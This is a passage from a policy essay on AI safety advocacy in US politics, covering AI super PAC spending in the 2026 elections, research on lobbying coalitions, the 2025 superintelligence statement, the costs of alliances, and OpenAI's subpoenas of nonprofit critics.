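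A better measure would separate close races from safe ones and count dollars as well as seats. White's *Election results* does both, though it combines cryptocurrency and AI money. On election night, White listed 88 seats in which super PACs had spent during the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the dollars had gone to the winning side, because some of the races they lost were expensive. Even this measure doesn't show what would have happened without the spending.

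The national swing to the Democrats also affected the networks' win rates. In South Carolina's Senate race, American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost by about four points in a state Trump had won by 18 in 2024. In Montana, Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint, who lost in a district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* called reliably Republican. The swing also hurt Public First. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, so a network's win rate depended partly on how many Republicans it had chosen.

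The rates also leave out spending against candidates. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was its most expensive of the year, but it doesn't count towards the 41 of 48 because the network didn't back any of his opponents. Bores presumably counts as one of Public First's seven losses.

Finally, candidates can win and then disagree with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal rules to make sure AI develops "carefully and transparently". That could be compatible with the national framework Leading the Future requests or mean much stricter rules, and his position will be clearer when he has to vote on a bill.

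The spending totals need similar care. Sataua cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit gives more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own figures, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, for a total of more than $117 million. These larger figures probably include items that a count of spending on federal candidates would miss, such as the advertisements for Donalds and work by nonprofits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million, but the groups had not spent all of it.

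### Attention, counter-spending and silence

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The cryptocurrency industry is the usual example. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. But Republicans had also won the presidency and both chambers, so the spending wasn't the only possible cause. AI companies also face more public hostility than cryptocurrency firms did. In a 2026 NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

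The claim that money buys access is easier to believe, and it would explain the spending on safe seats. Spending on a sure winner does almost nothing to change who sits in Congress, but it's a cheap way to become known to someone who may be there for decades. Leading the Future also backed Jay Obernolte in his primary, praising his record on AI. He already wanted to override state laws, so the money can't explain that position, but it could help the network be heard when he drafts the next bill. Lobbyists similarly concentrate on their allies.

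There is good evidence that the spending provoked counter-spending. Public First started within months of Leading the Future, to oppose it, and outspent it in the Bores race. The Guardrails Alliance then opposed candidates because Leading the Future had supported them. Two of its three targets, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so industry support can also give an opponent something to campaign on.

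It is harder to establish whether the money makes politicians avoid AI regulation. An analyst in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) argued that one junior member of Congress would matter little to AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, likewise says that Leading the Future sought to intimidate lawmakers. Such a message can work even if voters don't notice it. American Mission's $372,000 campaign for Chris Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but politicians and their staff knew who had paid for it.

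Many candidates were not intimidated. Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had helped stop, won election to the Utah Senate after criticising AI super PACs. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, won seats in the US House with Public First's support. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

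These are all people who spoke up, though, and any such list would miss a legislator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill. To find out how common that is, a researcher could compare how many AI bills similar legislators sponsored before and after the Bores race, or interview staff about bills their offices dropped. Until someone does, we can say only that the spending did not end public discussion of the issue. Voters' anger about data centres probably protected some of these candidates, but it may not protect a legislator who proposes something less familiar, such as audits of frontier developers.

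The networks also need different amounts of influence to get what they want. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that anyone serious about regulation would need a broad coalition. He has an interest in discouraging his opponents, but he is right about the votes. A network content with no new law can succeed by keeping a minority of senators friendly, while supporters of binding rules have to win votes from lawmakers whom no AI safety donor has ever helped.

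## Building a coalition: partners, demands and rules

The quickest way for AI safety groups to reach legislators they don't know may be through organisations those legislators already trust, such as a union or a network of churches. But allies take up time and have their own demands, so groups sometimes prefer to lobby alone.

### Why groups ally or work alone

A group deciding whether to join an alliance has to compare its chances of success inside the alliance with its chances alone. Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, modelled the choice this way, using statistics on which groups joined coalitions and interviews with their representatives. She weighed any gain in the chance of success against each group's need for a distinct identity. A group that always appears as one of fifty names may struggle to explain to its donors what their money pays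 for.

She found that joining a coalition looked most worthwhile when it already included an organisation that others thought "pivotal" to success, when a group faced strong organised opposition, or when it represented a cause rather than its members' material interests. The costs probably outweighed the benefits when a group cared only about a narrow part of the issue, or when its potential allies seemed to have little to contribute. By this reasoning, a group that wants binding rules for frontier developers should look for allies because it faces well-funded opponents, while a group that wants to change one definition in a testing standard may do better alone.

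Later research mostly supports the idea that weakness leads groups to ally. Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023. The data supported 11 of the 12 hypotheses that weaker groups are more likely to ally, but also five of the seven that stronger groups are. Both can be true if the very weakest groups lack the means to join a coalition. Third parties also seem to help bring groups together, since all three hypotheses about their role were supported, though three is a small number. Journals may also be more likely to publish hypotheses that the data supported.

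Coalition members seldom do equal work. For *Lobbying Together*, Hula interviewed 130 lobbyists and interest group leaders in transport, education and civil rights, and divided coalition members into three types. Core members start the coalition, set its strategy and supply most of the money and staff. Specialists care about particular provisions and contribute expertise on those. Peripheral members lend their names and do little else, often in return for information or for something to show their own supporters. Most of the 130 groups that signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act were presumably peripheral.

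### Which beliefs partners can trade

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework in the 1980s to explain policy conflicts that last a decade or more. They argued that some of a coalition's beliefs are much easier to change than others.

Deep beliefs are a person's views of human nature and basic values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality. They apply to every subject, and Sabatier compared changing them to a religious conversion.

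Policy beliefs are beliefs about one field, including how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare matters most, whether government or the market should deal with it, and which level of government should decide. Advocacy coalitions form around these beliefs. People rarely give up their policy beliefs, and when a whole field changes direction, the cause is usually an external event such as an election or a disaster.

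Secondary beliefs are about means, such as which agency should enforce a rule, how large the fines should be, or whether a company should report an incident within three days or 15 days. People revise these beliefs when they see new evidence and will trade them for something else they want.

A coalition should therefore bargain over secondary beliefs and leave the others alone. A union doesn't have to accept that AI could escape human control before it can support an audit requirement, and an AI safety group that tries to convert the union first will probably waste a year. But a question can be secondary for one partner and fundamental for another. Many AI safety groups care about state laws mainly as a means of making models safer, while a conservative who believes in states' rights has a policy belief about which level of government should decide. If the AI safety group offers to give up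 state laws in return for stronger federal rules, its ally will feel betrayed by what the group considers a sensible trade. It helps to ask each partner early on what it would accept in exchange for each part of the demand, because any part it wouldn't trade for anything is not secondary for that partner.

The framework is easier to use as a checklist than to test, because researchers can't observe beliefs directly. They infer them from testimony and publications, in which people say what they think will persuade. The framework also explains lasting coalitions better than temporary ones, such as the alliance against federal preemption.

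After an AI conference in Berkeley in 2025, Leicht argued in *A Coalition For The Future* that AI safety groups should ally with "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. Both groups believe that AI will transform the world and could do great good, and he feared that party politics would otherwise pull them into opposing camps. Under his proposed deal, safety groups would get federal safety rules and accelerationists would get a federal override of state laws. Few people he met at the conference would have refused this deal, but people who attend a conference to talk to their opponents are probably unusually willing to compromise.

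The two sides agree on how important AI is but disagree about how dangerous it is and what government should do about it. According to Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, shared beliefs on those last two questions hold coalitions together. So their framework suggests that the two sides could strike a single bargain but would have trouble staying allies afterwards, when someone has to defend, interpret and amend the law.

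### Whether coalitions win more often

Officials want to know what a measure would do and who would support or oppose it. Political scientists call the first technical information and the second political information, a distinction that *List of Key Terms*, a glossary for research on public comments, credits to Nelson and Yackee (2012). One expert can supply technical information, but a coalition can supply political information much better because its membership shows who supports the measure.

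Researchers disagree about whether forming a coalition changes decisions. Nelson and Yackee studied US rulemaking, in which agencies invite written comments on a draft regulation before issuing the final version. Pritoni and colleagues count this work among the studies that link coalitions to success, but they list several others in which groups that formed coalitions had less influence than groups that didn't. A coalition's success seems to depend on its members, the issue and the part of government it lobbies.

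Diversity has attracted the most attention. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It looked at how many kinds of interest, such as businesses and charities, each coalition included and whether the coalition got what it wanted. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success than less diverse ones on issues that attracted many advocates, but less success on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that when many people are watching, policymakers worry more about making a decision without broad support, and outside pressure gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences. On an issue that gets little attention, a mixed coalition still has to coordinate its members but gains little from its breadth.

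In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoffrey Lorenz introduces his research on which bills US congressional committees choose to consider. He reasoned that committee chairs don't want to spend time on bills that will fail later, and that support from many different industries and causes suggests a bill won't. Using organisations' positions on more than 4,700 bills, he found that committees favoured bills with diverse supporters. Neither the number of supporters nor their campaign contributions had the same effect.

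Maraam Dwidar's research on federal agencies agrees with Lorenz about diversity but not about size. She analysed comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 proposed rules between 2005 and 2015. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) reports that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with different kinds of organisation, and that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. Agencies did not favour bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. In a separate study of groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021), Dwidar found that influence was associated with having diverse members and enough money, not with working in a coalition by itself.

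Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence when an issue got little attention. This may be compatible with Junk's result, though the two seem to conflict, because Junk asked when diverse coalitions do better than uniform ones, while Dwidar's result concerns coalitions in general. They also studied different institutions. Agency officials have to answer technical comments even when the public isn't paying attention, but a minister or committee chair can ignore a subject until doing so becomes embarrassing.

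Agreement across groups may matter too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office had reviewed before publication. They expected lobbying to work best when the groups agreed, and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. An alliance of nonprofits may therefore need at least one business partner to influence that review. More generally, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that policymakers respond to the overall structure of a conflict (who is on each side) rather than the resources of individual lobbying groups.

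None of these studies proves that coalitions caused the results, because groups choose their coalitions. Hojnacki's findings suggest that this could mislead us in either direction. If groups ally when they face strong opposition, coalitions will form on the hardest fights and lose many of them, which makes allying look less effective than it is. It will look more effective than it is if groups wait for a pivotal organisation to join, since coalitions will then form around campaigns that are already going well. Researchers can adjust for how much conflict an issue attracts, but not easily for what lobbyists privately knew about their chances. They could avoid the problem with an experiment that sends legislative offices the same request with either a uniform or a mixed list of supporters, chosen at random, though this would not measure the work that partners do for each other.

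On balance, the evidence suggests that who joins a coalition matters more than how many join, especially in a legislature. For AI policy, Junk's findings suggest using a diverse coalition for a federal bill that dozens of organisations are already fighting over, and a small group of like-minded experts for an obscure question, such as how a government institute should measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Most of this research comes from the United States and the European Union, and only six of the 80 articles in Pritoni and colleagues' review covered Britain, so it is a weaker guide for British campaigners.

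### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to focus on present harms, such as biased decisions and surveillance, or on future systems that could endanger whole societies. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two sides cooperate through "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

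They set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because the parties don't have time to argue it through. Both sides must also share a practical problem that needs urgent action.

Disinformation produced with AI could meet both conditions. People worried about the present want to protect voters from manipulation, and people worried about the future think a society that can't establish basic facts will handle advanced AI badly, so both could support the same law. Stix and Maas also suggest norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and rules against opaque systems that shape people's behaviour.

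The case for cooperation rests partly on history. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley came to represent the whole field of nanotechnology, and its experts arguably missed a chance to influence policy. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These are only three cases, but they show that experts can gain from agreeing. They are weaker evidence that people with different aims can, because the scientists in the two successful cases had much more in common than a civil rights lawyer and a researcher worried about superintelligence do.

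The main objection is that such agreements break down when somebody drafts the details, because the details depend on the reasons people left out. Suppose a civil rights group and an AI safety group both call for independent audits of AI companies. The civil rights group wants auditors to look for discrimination in hiring and lending, and the AI safety group wants them to check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. They may also disagree about which companies to cover, since even a small firm can sell a discriminatory hiring tool. The civil rights group will want the results published, but a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. The drafting of the EU's code of practice had a similar outcome, which suited AI safety groups better than civil rights groups.

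Stix and Maas acknowledge much of this. They say such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits, and that it should be a stopgap. Agreeing too quickly could also end a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about an agreement on vague principles, such as that developers should be responsible, which would hide the disagreement without producing any policy. They recommend tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

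That is good advice, but it makes agreement harder, because each named test gives a partner a reason to object. Partners should draft at least the disputed clauses before they announce anything. If they can't agree on them in private, they are unlikely to do better when a sponsor needs an answer the same afternoon. Stix and Maas admit that the condition of urgency is also a problem. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away may reasonably prefer to keep arguing.

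### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement with a single demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The signatories had little else in common. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. A short preamble lists worries from people losing their economic role and civil liberties to human extinction, without ranking them. A signatory could sign for any of these reasons, which makes the statement a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

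The statement's demand is more definite than a call for responsible AI, but it leaves out much that a law would need. A drafter would have to define superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, in terms a regulator could measure. The drafter would also have to decide who judges whether scientists agree, how to determine public support, and what to do about developers in other countries. Bannon and Rice might well disagree on these questions, especially on the powers of international bodies. The statement didn't ask a particular government to adopt a particular text, so the signatories didn't have to find out whether they agreed on the details.

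The broad list probably made it easier for others to sign, since no one could dismiss the demand as belonging to one party. But Leicht, who wanted a deal with the accelerationists, called a statement demanding the prohibition of superintelligence "divisive" and said it had confirmed many observers' biggest concerns about the AI safety movement. A demand can unite people who distrust AI companies but drive away those who would settle for safety tests. Whether that is a mistake depends on whose support the campaign needs. Passing a national law on audits probably requires support from some of the people who would settle for tests, while a campaign to get a ban taken seriously may not.

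### The Alliance for a Better Future

The Alliance for a Better Future was set up to raise concern about AI among conservatives, an audience that established AI safety groups have often had trouble reaching. The superintelligence statement, by contrast, was signed by both conservatives and progressives.

There are good reasons to build such an organisation. In their research on state legislatures, Jacobson and colleagues identified who speaks for a bill as one possible trigger of a partisan reaction. A Republican staffer may hear out a conservative who talks about families, faith or local control, but assume that a group with roots in Silicon Valley is asking for something else. A standing organisation can also return to the same office, answer questions and keep track of amendments, which signatories rarely do.

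Such an organisation can't demonstrate broad support by itself, because its members come from one side. In Hula's terms, it is most useful as a specialist that works with others who reach different legislators. It also has to be credible to its own audience. Conservatives will want to know who founded and funds it, and may react badly if they decide that outsiders designed it to win them over. The controversy over Horizon's fellows in Congress suggests that an organisation should publish this information before a journalist asks for it.

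We should judge the Alliance by whether conservative legislators sponsor, amend or vote for legislation they otherwise would not have. Dwidar's finding that agencies gave bipartisan coalitions no preference is a reason for caution, but it may not apply to Congress, because the Senate usually needs votes from both parties to pass a law, while an agency can issue a rule without them.

### Putting a coalition together

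Building a coalition starts with writing the narrowest demand that every intended partner can sign and that would still be worth winning. "Protect AI whistleblowers" is too vague because it doesn't specify what an employee may report or to whom. A better demand is that employees of frontier developers be able to report a serious danger to a federal agency without losing their jobs, even if the company has broken no law. A union could support this because it protects workers, and an AI safety group could support it because employees may be the first to see a dangerous test result. A civil rights group might ask for discrimination to count as a danger, which the partners should settle before they approach a sponsor.

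A demand can also become too narrow. If the partners remove everything that any of them dislikes, they may ask companies to do only what those companies already do voluntarily. Each organisation should therefore decide beforehand, on its own, what minimum demand would justify the effort.

The next task is to recruit partners who can reach officials you can't. If a bill needs 15 votes in a committee and the founding groups have good relations with ten of its members, a veterans' organisation that knows three of the others could help much more than a famous group that knows the same ten. So it makes sense to list the officials whose agreement you need, find out which organisations each one listens to, and approach those first. If one of them is pivotal in Hojnacki's sense, its decision to join will also bring in others.

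A long list of signatories is less useful than it looks. A few national advocacy organisations lead the vast majority of the mobilising in public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*. Experienced officials know this and may treat 100 signatures as the opinion of the one group that collected them.

Some useful partners also talk to the other side. Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues argue in *The Logic of Brokerage* that groups that broker between opposing camps can become lasting insiders, but risk their reputation and may alienate their own members. A coalition can use a broker's knowledge of what opponents would accept, but it should agree in advance what the broker may offer them. Otherwise, members will hear about a compromise from someone else and assume the worst.

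Once the partners have joined, they need to decide who will draft, who will work with committee staff and who will talk to the press. Coalitions suffer from free-riding, where a member enjoys the result but leaves the work to others. Hojnacki (1998), in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, studied coalitions on five issues and found that groups did this less when they coordinated their activities and interacted often. Her explanation is that free-riding puts a group's reputation at risk only if its allies can see what it contributes. A shared list of who will visit which office by what date, reviewed on a weekly call, would make contributions visible with little effort. Peripheral members don't need to join the call if the coalition is relying only on their names.

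The partners must also agree who speaks for the coalition. One workable rule is that a spokesperson may defend only the agreed text, while members may argue for anything else under their own names. An AI safety group can then talk about extinction, and a union can talk about layoffs. But they should give officials consistent accounts of what the measure does, because a committee aide who hears two conflicting descriptions of a clause will probably doubt both.

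Finally, the partners have to decide how the coalition will change its position. Legislators amend bills at short notice, and a sponsor may need to know that evening whether the coalition can accept a longer reporting deadline in return for two more votes. If every member has to agree, the answer will come too late or the most stubborn member will decide it. If the core members decide alone, others may find their names attached to something they oppose.

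As a compromise, the coalition can write down in advance which terms the core members may trade and which need everyone's consent. The core members should be free to trade only terms that all the partners regard as secondary. For the other terms, members could have a fixed time to object, perhaps 24 hours, and anyone who can't accept the result could withdraw without the others attacking them. A member who withdraws should tell the sponsor's office directly, before an opponent does.

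## What joining a coalition costs

Even a well-run coalition has drawbacks for its members. The shared demand may become vaguer, and members may lose the freedom to make their own deals. Allies can embarrass each other or make each other look partisan. Coalition work also takes staff time, and opponents may retaliate. Groups that stay out avoid most of these problems but face others.

### A vaguer demand

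A coalition can grow by using words that its members understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch called such a coalition a "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). The more meanings a word has, the more people can agree that the thing it names is important. Asking for a definition threatens to split the alliance, so alliances that discourage the question tend to last longer.

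Critch's example was consciousness. Between 2008 and 2018 he had about 30 long conversations with people who said they were conscious, most of them academics, and asked what they meant. Working from memory and few notes, he later listed 17 different answers, ranging from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to the sense of balance. Nearly everyone valued whatever they had described, and most were surprised to hear the other answers. Some readers objected that such informal conversations couldn't support his conclusions about consciousness, but the idea of a conflationary alliance doesn't depend on his list.

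Critch suggested that "safety" might be another such word, though he declined to argue the point. "AI safety" does seem to fit. ARI uses it to mean preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A parents' group may use it to mean that chatbots don't encourage children to harm themselves, and a civil rights group may use it to mean that hiring software doesn't discriminate. If 20 organisations held the first view, 30 the second and 50 the third, all 100 could sign a letter demanding safe AI. But a legislator could then satisfy 80 of them with a bill that never mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

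Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorized agreements, in which partners agree on a particular measure while knowing that they disagree about the reasons for it. Members of a conflationary alliance, by contrast, may not discover their disagreement until an official settles what their shared word means. When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias, people who had thought "safety" included discrimination learned that the government did not use the word that way.

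A coalition can check whether its members want the same thing by asking each one separately which clause of their proposal it most wants to keep. If the answers have nothing in common, the members are probably using the same word for different aims.

Supporters of broad alliances reply that a coalition can include people with different motives and still make a clear demand. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group accepts anyone worried about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. This works for a demand as simple as a pause, but officials are unlikely to accept something so drastic unless they understand the danger, and allies who talk only about jobs or deepfakes won't explain it.

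### Less freedom to make a deal

Lock-in happens when a group would accept an offer if it were acting alone but refuses because its allies would feel betrayed. AI safety groups face this risk over state laws, because their allies who believe in states' rights would not trade those laws away.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a group turned down an offer because of its allies or because the offer was bad, though the group's own staff may know. If they discuss how partners will react before they discuss what the offer would do, the group is probably locked into the coalition.

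AI safety groups may also become locked into old demands, because the technology changes quickly. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 post by Leicht, gives two examples: a pause at the level of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was new when the 2023 pause letter appeared, and rules for models trained with more than about 10^25 calculations. Leicht thought a movement built around either demand would already be unworkable, partly because companies had found ways to improve models other than using more computing power in training. A few experts can revise a proposal in a week, but thousands of people who have campaigned for it may see the revision as a betrayal.

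Being locked into a coalition can also help its members. If opponents know that each member will settle separately, they can win members over one at a time with small concessions. A coalition that has promised to stay together may get a better offer. But this helps only if opponents need a deal, which they don't if they are content with no law at all.

### Blame for what allies say and do

AI safety supporters have argued in particular about whether to work with populist conservatives. Leicht credits Steve Bannon and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn with channelling the public opposition that led 99 senators to reject the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Those who favour an alliance say that allies don't have to agree about everything, and that many conservatives also fear rule by unaccountable technology companies and reject the idea that America must sacrifice everything to beat China.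 Conservatives have more power in Washington than AI ethics groups do.

Others reply that most of these conservatives' complaints are about other problems, such as sexualised chatbots and suppression of conservative opinions. They doubt that nationalists, some of whom want the United States to leave the United Nations, would support limits on AI agreed with China. They also suspect that loyalty to Trump would outweigh any commitment on AI. If they are right, the alliance could win a single vote but would be a poor basis for a campaign lasting years.

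In his essay on the tech right, Leicht argues that if populists replaced the tech right in the Trump administration, they would make worse AI policy because they understand the technology less. He adds that congressional Republicans would then agree with the White House more often, leaving outsiders fewer divisions to exploit.

But the same essay offers a reason to seek conservative allies. Leicht thinks David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked AI safety advocates partly because it was politically safe. No Republican senator belonged to their movement, whereas attacking people worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the party. If so, Republican allies would make it politically riskier to attack AI safety groups.

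An ally's conduct can damage a group more than the ally's opinions do. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Posting on an open server does not make someone a member or an ally, but the connection was enough to bring PauseAI into coverage of the attack.

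The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem with an employee. It hired John Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Leaving a coalition partner is harder than dismissing an employee, especially just before a vote.

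A group can recognize this drawback when officials and journalists ask it to explain somebody else's words. Some campaigners think the drawback is worth accepting, because militant protest can help moderate groups by drawing attention to an issue. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular, but Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation. Moderate groups then made progress on policy. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the research, warns that violence can instead discredit a whole movement. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only if people see them as clearly separate from the militants, which is difficult when both depend on the same few funders.

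### A party label

A group can come to be seen as partisan because of its allies or its own staff's opinions. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* therefore argues that advocates should keep quiet about unrelated subjects. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. If she posted about zoning reform between interviews, people would start to wonder whether she really believed her own warning.

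The essay accepts that AI safety is political, because it involves regulating rich companies and negotiating treaties. It objects to "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East, because they drive away people who might have agreed about AI. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on other issues, that their public figures keep their other causes private, and that they cultivate champions in both parties.

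The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became partisan in the United States even though its message was universal. But according to the essay, fossil fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars associating the issue with the left, and the remedies resembled things the left already wanted. Silence on other subjects would not have prevented either. AI companies have money too, and regulating them already sounds left-wing to many Republicans. So silence has little downside and probably helps, but a campaign also needs Republican sponsors.

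The argument also applies less to coalitions than to personal posts. An AI safety group that works with a union to protect whistleblowers at AI companies is still working on AI safety. It would be taking up a second cause if it endorsed a higher minimum wage at the union's request, but the partners can agree at the start not to make such requests.

One reader drew the opposite lesson, that safety advocates had lost natural allies by avoiding the left. He thought the left's distrust of commercial motives might have stopped some advocates from joining AI companies. The essay's author answered that much of the left believes AI doesn't work, which is hard to reconcile with fearing its power, and that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. Democrats have since won Congress, but bills still need votes from some Republican senators, so being identified with Democrats is still a problem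 for advocates.

Staying out of coalitions doesn't guarantee a neutral reputation. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as slightly to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democrat, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Such remarks are a less reliable sign of a group's reputation than whether legislators from one party stop co-sponsoring its bills.

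### Time, money and credit

Encode had three full-time staff in 2025. If they each worked 40 hours a week and the group spent five hours a week on each of four coalitions, coalition work would take a sixth of its staff time, not counting meetings with legislators. A group is spending too much time on coalitions when its staff spend more time keeping partners informed than talking to officials.

Coalition members have to share credit, which makes it harder to raise money. Leicht thought PauseAI's contribution to defeating the moratorium was tiny compared with Bannon's, and a donor who agreed might reasonably fund something else. But Leicht also thought the small role helped, because the moratorium's supporters couldn't dismiss the opposition as the work of AI safety donors.

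People usually defend spending time on partners by saying that partners bring support a small group could never build itself. Leicht praises Encode for combining its reputation as a youth organisation with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Many people already cared about that problem, so Encode didn't have to persuade them that it mattered.

### Retaliation and the OpenAI subpoenas

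In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. They included Encode, a watchdog called the Midas Project, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, was suing the company, which was trying to restructure its for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, the California safety bill then before the legislature.

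Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at his home in August, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, which is fiercely critical of OpenAI, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Most were about links to Musk or to a bid to buy OpenAI's assets, but one was for the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, another for all documents about OpenAI's governance, and another for all documents and communications about SB 53.

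The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said neither he nor his organisation had been involved in the lawsuit. He said he had received what amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former OpenAI employee and member of the public they had spoken to about the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said subpoenas were a routine way to gather evidence and that the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He said a request for "all" documents was standard language that lawyers later narrow through negotiation. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes an attorney for the company, Ann O'Leary, accusing the groups of avoiding questions about who funded them. Calvin and Johnston both said they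 had no funding from Musk. Calvin also said OpenAI had asked California's governor to waive SB 53's requirements for companies that do evaluation work with the federal government.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding groups that supported his case, but that doesn't explain why it needed every communication about a state bill. Lawyers often begin with broad requests, but these are much more frightening to an organisation with three employees than to another large company.

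Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and he said OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for, but insurers then refused to cover his organisation. At least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

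The subpoenas show how joining one ally's fight can expose the others. A coalition's emails contain its members' strategy and contacts, and an opponent may get some of those emails by subpoenaing the smallest member. Partners should write to each other knowing that an opponent may read it, and decide beforehand who will pay for a lawyer. Publishing the names of funders would address OpenAI's main stated concern, though it could deter donors who fear being subpoenaed themselves.

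Retaliation can also backfire. SB 53 became law, and Calvin's account of the subpoena drew public support from several former OpenAI employees and board members. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected, saying the company should avoid tactics that make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. But Calvin told the whole story only after the governor signed the bill, and we don't know whether other groups chose to say nothing.

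### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht thinks these costs are reason enough not to build a popular AI safety movement. When he wrote his post, PauseAI's protests were attracting more support, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI were about to publish a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

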